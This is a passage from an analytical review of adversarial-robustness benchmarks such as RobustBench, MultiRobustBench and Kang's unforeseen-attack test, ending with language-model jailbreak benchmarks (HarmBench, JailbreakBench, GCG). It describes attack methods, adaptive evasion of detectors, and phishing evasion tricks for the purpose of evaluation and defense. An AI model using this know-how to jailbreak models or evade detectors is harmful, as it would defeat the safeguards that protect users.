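| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recoloring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

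Training against l-infinity changes gave most of the protection against recoloring that training on recolored images did, but it gave almost no protection against spatial changes. This is probably because recoloring changes many pixel values by moderate amounts, much as an l-infinity attack does. By contrast, moving a sharp edge by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255/255.

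The network in the last row trained against a broader set of changes. Laidlaw and his co-authors wanted to allow any change that people can't see, but nobody can compute that set, so they used a distance called LPIPS as a stand-in. LPIPS passes two images through a neural network and compares the rescaled signals inside its layers. In a study with about 14,000 judgments, people saw an original and an altered image for one second each and said whether they were the same. How often people noticed each type of attack correlated closely with its average LPIPS distance (r = 0.94).

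Perceptual adversarial training follows the usual formula but limits the attacker by LPIPS distance instead of a norm. The resulting network correctly classified 27.8% of images under all four attacks, none of which it had seen in training. Training directly on all four, again using the worst attack for each image, reached 21.4% and took about four times as long. However, an attack designed for the LPIPS budget reduced the perceptually trained network's accuracy to 9.8%.

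This network's l-infinity accuracy of 28.7% is 20 points below that of the network trained for that norm, and would put it near the bottom of RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table. A user who wanted broad protection would have to look far down the list and could not identify this network from the ranking.

### Attacks that the defender did not expect

Real attackers can also invent new ways to alter an image. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures robustness to six attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on: l1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG-compressed form of an image, and patterns resembling fog, snow and a striped texture. The attacker optimizes the fog or snow to cause a mistake, whereas RobustBench's corruption tables use random versions.

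For each attack, Kang and colleagues choose six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆, and compare the network with ones trained for that attack:

$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the network under } A \text{ at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy of networks trained against } A \text{ at } \varepsilon_k}$$

A network that keeps half as much accuracy as the specialists scores 50. Kang's group trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained with different l-infinity budgets and the l2-trained version that did best on the six unexpected attacks.

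| Training budget | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | Mean score on six unexpected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, best version | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

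Training against l-infinity changes with a budget of up to 4/255 helped against every attack. As the training budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, the l-infinity score kept rising while the score on unexpected attacks fell. Someone who looked only at the l-infinity column would have chosen the network trained at 16/255 and lost almost 5 points on unexpected attacks.

Kang and colleagues concluded that l-infinity testing gives a misleading picture. But in their results, accuracy against l-infinity attacks and accuracy against other attacks still rise together at 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Their results do show that a leaderboard with a much larger budget could reward networks for getting worse against other attacks. They also suggest that l2 training transfers better to other attacks than l-infinity training does. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same on ImageNet-100, where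 an l2-trained network withstood all five of their attacks on 12.3% of images and an l-infinity-trained one on 0.5%.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of test into a leaderboard for CIFAR-10. It tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. As in Kang's test, a network's score on an attack is its accuracy as a percentage of a specialist's. One table ranks the networks by their average score and the other by their lowest.

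The best average score was 67.76, from a network trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity changes with the help of unlabeled images. A network trained only against l2 changes, with a million generated images, came second at 65.44, so training against one norm can work nearly as well on average as training against three. But the best score in the worst-case table was 3.30, which means every network scored 3.30 or lower against at least one attack. If a specialist keeps 60% accuracy against an attack, a score of 3.30 means an accuracy of about 2%, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

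The networks were least robust to attacks that warp the image or move its pixels. A network trained for RobustBench's usual l-infinity budget had the highest score on elastic warping, at only 38.48. It was seventh in the average ranking, behind several networks meant to resist many attacks.

Dai and colleagues also found that some techniques that raise RobustBench scores don't carry over. In separate experiments with perceptual adversarial training, adding a million generated images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Smaller networks generally beat larger ones, possibly because the larger ones fit the training attack too closely. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score because accuracy under elastic warping fell.

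Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient, and they never claimed that their score covered other attacks. They test networks under the threat model used in training because a defense should be tested against the attacks it is meant to resist. In 2021 they named sparse changes, several norms at once and unseen perturbations as candidates for new tables. Five years later, the adversarial tables still covered only the l-infinity and l2 norms.

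### Are AutoAttack's changes too easy to detect?

Lorenz and colleagues raised the opposite objection, that the benchmark's attack is unrealistically strong. They argued that a change of 8/255 leaves such obvious traces that a simple detector would stop it, so a network's accuracy under AutoAttack is a poor measure of its safety in practice.

Their detector uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. It measures the strength of each pattern and passes the results to a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. One version of the detector examines only the image, and another examines signals inside the classifier. An attack then counts as successful only if it fools the classifier and the detector misses it:

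$$\text{undetected success}=\text{attack success rate}\times\text{share of attacked images missed}$$

Lorenz and colleagues compared AutoAttack with several older attacks. Two of these, DeepFool and an l2 attack by Carlini and Wagner, look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The table shows how often each attack succeeded without being detected. The ImageNet photographs are shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

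| Attack | CIFAR-10, image only | CIFAR-10, internal signals | ImageNet, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 9.8% | 15.1% | 45.7% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 14.9% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.7% | 40.7% | 48.3% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the image-only detector caught every attacked image. If half the test images were unaltered, the published scores imply that it also flagged about 8% of those. Against DeepFool it did little better than guessing, flagging 47% of the attacked images and, by the same calculation, 42% of the unaltered ones.

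The comparison is of limited use because Lorenz and colleagues attacked only undefended networks. Tiny changes fool an undefended network, so DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack can stop after making a tiny change. Auto-PGD searches for the highest loss anywhere within the budget and makes much larger changes than necessary. With a budget of 1/255, AutoAttack got past the image-only detector on ImageNet about as often as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner did, although the detector that used internal signals still caught most of AutoAttack's images. On a network that withstands small changes, DeepFool would need large ones too, and those might be as easy to detect as Auto-PGD's. The study didn't test this on any of RobustBench's networks.

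A more basic reply is that AutoAttack was not designed to evade detectors. A white-box attacker who knows about the detector can adapt the attack to it, for instance by penalizing changes that strengthen the wave patterns it detects. Detectors have a poor record against attackers who do this. The one that Tramèr's group re-tested in 2020, for example, caught nothing once the group adapted the attack to it. The Fourier detector is a different one and may be harder to fool, but the evidence from Lorenz and colleagues is about an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists.

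Their objection does support the narrower point that RobustBench leaves out the protection a detector could add, because it scores the classifier alone. A company that combined the two might stop almost every attack by people who simply downloaded AutoAttack. Lorenz and colleagues also found that detection became easier at higher resolutions. The undetected success rate on ImageNet at 8/255 fell from 11.0% at 32 pixels to 0.7% at 128 pixels, so results on CIFAR-10's tiny images may be a poor guide to larger ones.

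### The price in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists each network's clean accuracy, but it doesn't show how accurate the network might have been without adversarial training. Bunzel set out to supply that comparison in VanillaBench, which covers 186 networks from RobustBench's four adversarial tables. The cost is the difference between the network's clean accuracy and that of an ordinary, or "vanilla", network. Since there is no single right choice of ordinary network, Bunzel used several:

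- the best result on a public list of image classifiers, the median result, and the median of the top ten, each with and without networks that used extra data;
- the best result available by the year the robust network came out;
- an ordinary network with the same architecture, or a similar one if there was no published figure.

The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column uses only exact architecture matches, with the number of networks in brackets.

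| Dataset and budget | Against the best network | Against the same or a similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

The first column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness. The best ordinary classifiers, at 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, often have newer architectures and train on huge collections of extra images, so a robust WideResNet would trail them even if adversarial training didn't reduce accuracy. Comparing against the best network available in the same year makes almost no difference, because the records on these lists are several years old. On ImageNet, the loss is 17.88 points against the best classifier and 9.48 against the median one.

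Matching the architecture is the fairest comparison, but the CIFAR-100 figure looks wrong. Bunzel reports that a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the figure used for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100. If the wrong number went into the calculation, the average of 17.47 is too high and the 13.96 from ten exact matches is more trustworthy.

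Even exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Many of the robust networks were trained on extra images, while the ordinary ones mostly come from papers that used the standard training set. The extra images may hide part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

Only a few networks beat their matched baselines in clean accuracy, and none by more than 0.4 points. On ImageNet, the largest margin probably belongs to an undefended ResNet-50 that seems to have been included by mistake. On CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm, it belongs to a network with 95.74% clean accuracy, which Croce and colleagues had already noted was higher than that of the undefended network in their collection (94.78%). A MeanSparse network in the same table beats its baseline by 0.17 points. Robustness at the small l2 budget of 0.5 may therefore not reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At the usual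 l-infinity budgets it still does, although by less than it used to. The average robust ImageNet network in the tables had a clean accuracy of 62.56% in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 classifies 96.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and essentially none under a strong attack. The robust version from 2023 scores 92.44% and 67.31%. If a share p of all images comes from attackers, the two networks get equally many right when

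$$96.0\,(1-p)=92.44\,(1-p)+67.31\,p,\qquad p\approx 0.05$$

If fewer than about one image in 20 is attacked, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. Someone filtering illegal images might still prefer the robust network, because a mistake that an attacker chooses can do more damage than a random one.

### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Bai and colleagues, is meant to avoid a choice between accuracy on clean images and robustness to attacks. It runs an ordinary classifier and a robust one on the same image and mixes their class probabilities, without retraining either network.

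Suppose the mixture gives the robust network a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. On an attacked image, the ordinary network might give a wrong class a probability of 1, while the robust network gives the right class 0.9 and that wrong class 0.05. The mixture then gives the right class 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the wrong class 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, so its answer is right. On an unaltered image, the robust network might give a wrong class 0.40 and the right class 0.35, while the ordinary network gives the right class 0.98. The mixture then gives the right class 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.98 ≈ 0.60, so its answer is right even though the robust network's is wrong.

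Mixing works as long as the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. MixedNUTS therefore widens that difference before mixing by applying a nonlinear transformation to the robust network's scores.

Among the 98 networks in the main CIFAR-10 table, MixedNUTS comes closest to the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy, trailing it by 4.27 points. Its clean accuracy is 95.23%, compared with 93.68% for the network that leads on robust accuracy. MixedNUTS has lower robust accuracy than that network and has to run two networks for every image. A ranking by robust accuracy alone places it below the leader without accounting for its higher clean accuracy.

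### Calibration, fairness and privacy

Croce and colleagues used the Model Zoo to study other side effects. One was calibration, or whether a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

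Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. If a network gives every answer 40% confidence but is right 90% of the time, its calibration error is 50%. The undefended CIFAR-10 network had an error of 4%. The l-infinity networks averaged 21%, and the worst reached 70%. Almost all of them were underconfident, probably because training on altered images makes every prediction less certain.

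Much of this underconfidence is easy to fix by dividing all the logits by a constant below 1, which raises the network's confidence without changing its answers. This removed most of the difference in calibration between robust and ordinary networks. Some l2 networks were already well calibrated, and one had a calibration error of only 1.41%.

Robustness also varied between classes. Networks trained to resist l-infinity changes did especially badly on deer, while l2 networks did not. Croce and colleagues divided the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by its average, and found that this ratio fell as average robust accuracy rose. The ratio falls even if every class improves by the same amount, so this result doesn't by itself support their conclusion that better networks treat the classes more equally. With a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, the ratio drops from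 0.30 to 0.25 when the average rises from 50% to 60%, even if the weakest class stays just as far below the average.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied 326 ImageNet networks and compared adversarially trained ones with ordinary counterparts. Adversarial training made accuracy and confidence on unaltered images significantly less equal between classes, and calibration tended to get worse. The finding about classes doesn't contradict the earlier result, which compared robust networks with one another and measured their accuracy under attack.

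Croce and colleagues measured privacy by testing whether an observer could tell from a network's confidence which images it was trained on. Earlier research had suggested that adversarial training makes this easier, but their results were mixed, and some robust networks leaked less than an undefended one. Leakage depended mainly on how much better a network did on its training images than on new ones, and hardly at all on its robust accuracy. Early stopping, which prevents robust overfitting, should therefore protect privacy too.

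### Other images of the same objects

Croce and colleagues tested robust networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar photographs, and on CINIC-10, which has images from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher clean accuracy on both. Their robustness also generalized well to the new images, so it was not specific to the CIFAR-10 test set.

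Hesse and colleagues also found that adversarial training helped with sketches, silhouettes and other unusual versions of ImageNet objects, but they divided accuracy on those images by clean accuracy. A network that gets 80% of photographs and 40% of sketches right scores 0.50, while one that gets 65% and 36% right scores 0.55 despite recognizing fewer sketches. Their result means that adversarially trained networks lose a smaller share of their accuracy on unfamiliar images, but some may still make more mistakes on them.

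The CIFAR-10.1 test also helps check whether generated training images resemble the test set too closely. Croce and colleagues found no sign of this in 2021, but the networks they tested predate the ones that now lead the table, which were trained on 50 million or more generated images.

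## Whether a higher rank is progress in security or in science

Whether these omissions matter depends on what a defense is for. Carlini and colleagues list three common aims:

- stopping an attacker who wants to cause harm;
- finding out how a system behaves in the worst case, even if nobody attacks it;
- measuring how far machines are from human perception.

They say the aim should determine the test. Protecting a spam filter from outsiders requires a very different evaluation from checking the vision system of a self-driving car. *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022) gives a similar list, with general-purpose robustness in place of the comparison with people.

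### Worst cases and human perception

RobustBench's score fits the worst-case aim best. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. The chance that a million random tests include a failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^{6}}\approx 0.1\%$$

so random testing can hardly tell this system from one that never fails. An attack searches for the failure directly. If an image has no adversarial example within the budget, then no random noise of that size can make the network fail on it either.

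A higher rank means that the known attacks found failures around fewer images. But even the leading CIFAR-10 network fails on 26 images in 100, which is far too many for a designer who needs a guarantee. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) recommend certificates for that purpose in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* A system can look for a certificate for each incoming image and withhold its answer if it finds none. This is practical only for networks trained with certification in mind. On a small adversarially trained network, leading general-purpose certification methods could take five minutes per image and settled at most 80% of images.

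So far, a higher rank has meant a smaller gap between networks and people, which has shrunk from about 46 points in 2017 to about 17. Once networks come close to the estimated human score, this would no longer be safe to assume, because a network can also score higher by not responding to changes that people notice.

Most defense papers gave security as their motive, and there the value of a higher rank is much less clear.

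### The security critique

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined whether defense papers addressed any real security problem. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. A defense improves security only if it stops attacks that somebody might plausibly carry out.
2. Nearly all defense papers give the attacker a randomly chosen test image and allow only changes within a small norm budget.
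3. Real attackers can often choose their starting point, and they rarely need to keep their changes small.
4. A defense can therefore do better under the papers' rules without stopping any real attacker.

To support the claim about real attackers, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what their input has to preserve and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
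|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | None found |
| Keep the content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Look unsuspicious | Disguising a banned person's face to get past cameras and guards |
| Deliver certain content or carry out a function | Spam and malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

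The norm-bounded rules most closely describe the kind of attacker for which there was no example. Someone streaming video illegally doesn't need to keep changes small, because viewers want the stream to get through and will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen.

Gilmer and colleagues also went through the examples of attacks that defense papers had used. The most common was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. But an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic fines could use a clear spray that overexposes the photograph instead of an adversarial license plate, and the spray would also defeat a human reviewer.

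An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to change it at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the network gets one wrong. The expected number of tries is 1 divided by the error rate. Here is the result for the two WideResNet-28-10 networks compared in the last section, one trained normally and the other trained adversarially in 2023:

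| Average number of images needed | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Without changing any image | 25 | 13 |
| With white-box changes of up to 8/255 | 1 | 3 |

Adversarial training raises the number of images a white-box attack needs from one to three, but it nearly halves the number needed by an attacker with no technical skill. In a dissenting note in the paper, Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The table partly supports him, since white-box access reduces the number of images needed to attack the ordinary network from 25 to one. However, needing three images to attack the adversarially trained network is still not much of an obstacle.

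### What real attackers have done

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of attacks outside the laboratory. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database contained more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Apruzzese and colleagues then turned to a security company that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the company's detector had been unsure about 9,174 pages. The researchers went through 4,600 of them before they had 100 that could be adversarial examples, and recorded how each one might have confused the detector. These were the most common tricks, and some pages used several:

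| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Cropping, stretching or replacing a logo doesn't require gradients, and phishers have used some of these tricks for decades. The tricks also change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so robust accuracy at that budget doesn't measure how well a detector would handle them.

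However, the sample probably missed the attacks that matter most here. It included only pages that left the detector unsure, whereas PGD tends to make a network confident in a wrong answer, so a phishing page made with PGD might never have reached the company's analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how an attacker made a given page. In a 2023 talk, they said they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the absence of evidence in network intrusion, which suggests that little new evidence has appeared.

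An attacker also doesn't need gradients to find subtle changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, much as the Square Attack does. Gradient attacks have also become easier to build since 2022, now that an AI agent can attempt one for a few dollars, but an agent cannot give the attacker a company's private model.

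An attacker usually has to get past more than the model. At Facebook, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, the classifier that examines a post's content is the last of four layers of defense against spam. The others look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behavior. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. A more robust content classifier would help only against spammers who had passed the other three layers.

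*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports on tests of deployed systems with millions of users. Even attackers who knew everything about a system seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so the paper recommends cutting off anyone who submits several bad inputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed reported attacks and also found that defenders could largely deal with many of them without a robust model, for example by restricting and auditing how predictions are used.

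A robust network could be more valuable in a system that also limits an attacker's attempts. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) simulated a contest in which an attacker with full knowledge takes one PGD step per round, for up to 20 rounds, against a network drawn at random from a group. The attacker generally won, and adversarial training only slightly delayed the result. A slight delay barely helps if the attacker can try indefinitely, but it could be enough to stop the attack if the system locks the attacker out after a few failures. RobustBench's score doesn't measure this delay, because it records only whether an attack eventually succeeds.

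### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of norm-bounded testing have a standard reply to the security critique. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small changes a necessary but not sufficient form of robustness, and Mangal and colleagues call it a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. Let S be the changes within the norm budget and T everything that a real attacker can do. If T includes all of S, then

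$$\mathrm{RA}_T(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{RA}_S(f)$$

because any change that fools the network under the narrower rules is also available under the wider ones. A network with 0% robust accuracy against small changes therefore has 0% against this attacker too. That is a good reason not to rely on an undefended network. But the inequality only sets a ceiling, and raising the ceiling from 44% to 74% doesn't have to raise what is below it.

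Gilmer and colleagues tested this by considering an attacker who wants to get intimate pictures of another person past an automatic upload filter. The person has to stay recognizable, but the attacker can change the background in any way. As a stand-in, they used handwritten digits and the MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under its own l-infinity rules. Their attack could change any pixel outside the digit and a two-pixel margin around it, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit at a random position and angle. It typically took six tries to find a line that made the network misclassify the digit.

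Against this attacker, the best defense at the time did no better than an undefended network. Raising the budget would not have helped, because the altered digits were so far from the originals that a budget large enough to include them would also have included images of other digits.

On CIFAR-10, training against l-infinity changes also gave considerable protection against recoloring, though almost none against moved pixels. So one result on MNIST doesn't show that robustness to small changes is always useless against larger ones. How much a higher rank helps depends on the attacker and can't be determined from the ranking.

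Robustness to small changes is necessary only if the attacker can make them, and Evtimov and colleagues say that most relevant attackers cannot. Someone standing in front of a camera controls objects, not pixel values, and in their experiments an object that fooled a network in one video frame often failed to do so in another. A network that is fragile at 8/255 might still be good enough against such an attacker. The argument that this robustness is necessary is therefore most convincing for systems that accept digital files from strangers, such as upload filters. For malware, Carlini (2021) said that norm-bounded changes don't matter, because the attacker only has to preserve the program's function.

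### What researchers learned from robust networks

Gilmer and colleagues suggested presenting this work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security, which would be closer to its original purpose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. Evaluation is easy because, under the norm rule, any image close enough to a photograph of a cat counts as a cat, so researchers can test a network on many images that nobody has labeled. By 2018, according to Gilmer's group, the best solutions trained networks directly for the score and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

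The toy problem nonetheless taught researchers about the features that networks use. Mangal and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. The network has learned that tennis balls go with dogs, which is often true but isn't what makes an animal a dog. They argue that an adversarial change exposes the same kind of mistake, because something meaningless to people has changed the answer. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that had been altered to fool another network and labeled with that network's wrong answers. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified many ordinary images correctly. The alterations evidently contained patterns that help predict the class, even though people don't see them.

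Other researchers found that robust networks often transfer better to new tasks and that their gradients are easier for people to interpret. Croce and colleagues also mention their use in stabilizing the training of image generators. Mangal and colleagues add that a more accurate vision network can strengthen the safety guarantees that formal analysis gives for a whole camera-based system. Networks trained for robustness also tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust, but this correlation is no reason to expect each higher rank to bring a safer system.

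Little of this can be credited to the ranking. The best-known papers on features, transfer and interpretability date from 2019 and 2020, and the paper introducing RobustBench already listed such uses as a reason to care about robustness. RobustBench contributed later, mainly through the Model Zoo, which let Reznik's and Salvatore's groups, for example, each test more than a dozen networks. Salvatore's group also needed a robust accuracy for each network, measured in the same way, but neither study needed to know which network ranked first.

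In a 2019 keynote, Carlini proposed measuring progress by how much researchers learn instead of how much robustness they gain. He reviewed a series of broken defenses and named a lesson from each, including gradient masking and the importance of the attacker's loss. By that standard, k-winners-take-all may have contributed more than many networks ranked far above it, because researchers learned more from breaking it. Someone choosing a network to deploy would reasonably prefer the robustness ranking to Carlini's standard.

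### What a shared number speeds up and what it hides

The statistician David Donoho, writing about the history of data science, credited much of machine learning's success to the "common task framework", in which competitors use public training data to attempt the same prediction task and a referee automatically scores their entries on hidden test data. This speeds up research because people can accept that a method works without agreeing on why. The scores also let everyone see when a student's method beats a famous laboratory's, and by how much.

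RobustBench sets a common task and scores defenses automatically, but its test images, labels and attack are all public, so it also needs other people's attacks as a check.

Evtimov and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that attackers adapt when classifiers improve, while a test set of photographs stays the same. A benchmark with a fixed attack represents an attacker whose abilities never change, but real attackers can switch to inputs that the benchmark's designers didn't imagine. High accuracy under one set of attacks therefore doesn't show that a security problem is solved, even though high accuracy on an ordinary benchmark may be enough to call a task solved.

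Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, has argued that rankings of models tend to carry over to new data better than scores do. This is encouraging for RobustBench as long as the attack stays the same. But the rankings can change if the attack does, as they did when MultiRobustBench tested networks against nine kinds of attack.

In 2021, Raji and colleagues made the related criticism that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability, although each one contains only a particular task. Readers can make the same mistake with a column called "adversarial robustness", because the name sounds like a general property of a network. A name like "accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity changes of up to 8/255" would make the narrow scope clear.

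A single number can also mislead about the effort an attack takes, even when the setting is realistic. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the one that had sent the fewest queries won. The winners, two professional researchers, used 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-place entrant, working alone, needed 608 queries but finished on day 12. The dates exaggerate the difference in effort because the winners had partly been waiting to see what others did, but a real phisher might well still prefer the third-place method.

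### Did the leaderboards narrow research?

If the leaderboards narrowed research, the share of papers on small norm-bounded changes should have risen after 2020. There seems to be no count of papers by threat model that covers the years before and after that date, so the claim has no direct test. The limited evidence available suggests that the narrow focus came before the leaderboards.

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found the same norm-bounded rules in well over fifty recent defense papers. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, published a year before AutoAttack, Carlini (2019) put the number of defense papers at several hundred. Carlini later reflected that an early attack paper of his had covered all the common distance measures and more or less made them the standard. Croce and colleagues say they started with the l-infinity and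 l2 norms because these were already the most studied.

The same narrowness appeared in papers that weren't competing for a rank. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems. Convenience is a better explanation for these choices than a ranking of image defenses, because anyone can download CIFAR-10, but few people outside a company can examine its phishing detector. The ranking probably had little influence, since these were security researchers, most of them were studying attacks, and many must have started their work before RobustBench opened.

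Later surveys are less informative. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) says that most research still dealt with stand-alone models, white-box attackers and imperceptible changes, but it gives no numbers. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that the number of papers on attacks against models for tabular data, such as financial records, increased from 2018 to 2021 and then leveled off. The leaderboards may have drawn people away from tabular data, but many other things may have done so too. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, describes a gap between the attacks that academics study and the way organizations use AI, but that gap covers the whole field of AI security.

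Some research studied threats that the leaderboards left out. Apruzzese's group noticed a growing number of papers about attackers with limited knowledge or few queries, and MultiRobustBench, released in 2023, evaluated defenses against multiple types of attack.

RobustBench's own tables provide the best evidence of narrowing. In 2021, 22% of the entries in its two adversarial CIFAR-10 tables were for the l2 norm, but only 5% of those added between then and July 2026 were. Both tables offered the same test, software and publicity, so the existence of a ranking alone can't explain the difference. Researchers probably wanted to compete where most others already were, and a ranking can reinforce that preference because a new record attracts more attention in the larger table. So RobustBench may well have helped to keep research on a problem that the field had chosen years earlier.

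## Whether the same kind of ranking works for language models

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give the harmful answer anyway. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as a search for a prompt P such that

$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\,G)=\text{true}$$

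Here G is the harmful goal, LLM(P) is the model's answer, and the judge decides whether the answer fulfills the goal. The search resembles the one for an adversarial image, but a ranking like RobustBench also needs four things that are hard to get for text:

- an error that everyone recognizes as an error;
- a limit on what the attacker may do;
- an automatic attack strong enough to find most failures;
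- fixed, public models on which anyone can repeat the test.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Two benchmarks from early 2024 tried to bring order to the testing of jailbreaks. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, had found at least nine incompatible test procedures in earlier papers. They collected 510 harmful requests, which they call behaviors, and scored an attack g on a model f by its success rate:

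$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

The attack generates N prompts x₁ to x_N for behavior y. The model answers each one with up to T tokens (words or pieces of words), and the classifier c returns 1 if the answer carries out the behavior and 0 if not.

Mazeika's group ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defenses. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. The group still ranked models by the attacks' average success rate, a practice Carlini had criticized in DEEPSEC.

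The group also tried adversarial training with prompts from GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to change. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. The training helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG, just as training an image classifier against perturbations limited in one norm often helps less against those limited in another.

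JailbreakBench is closer to RobustBench. It reuses the website code, and five of RobustBench's developers worked on it. It has 100 harmful behaviors and 100 harmless requests on the same topics. Instead of running one fixed attack, it invites people to submit the prompts that their own attacks produced, and lists each attack's success rate beside the number of queries it needed. These were the first results:

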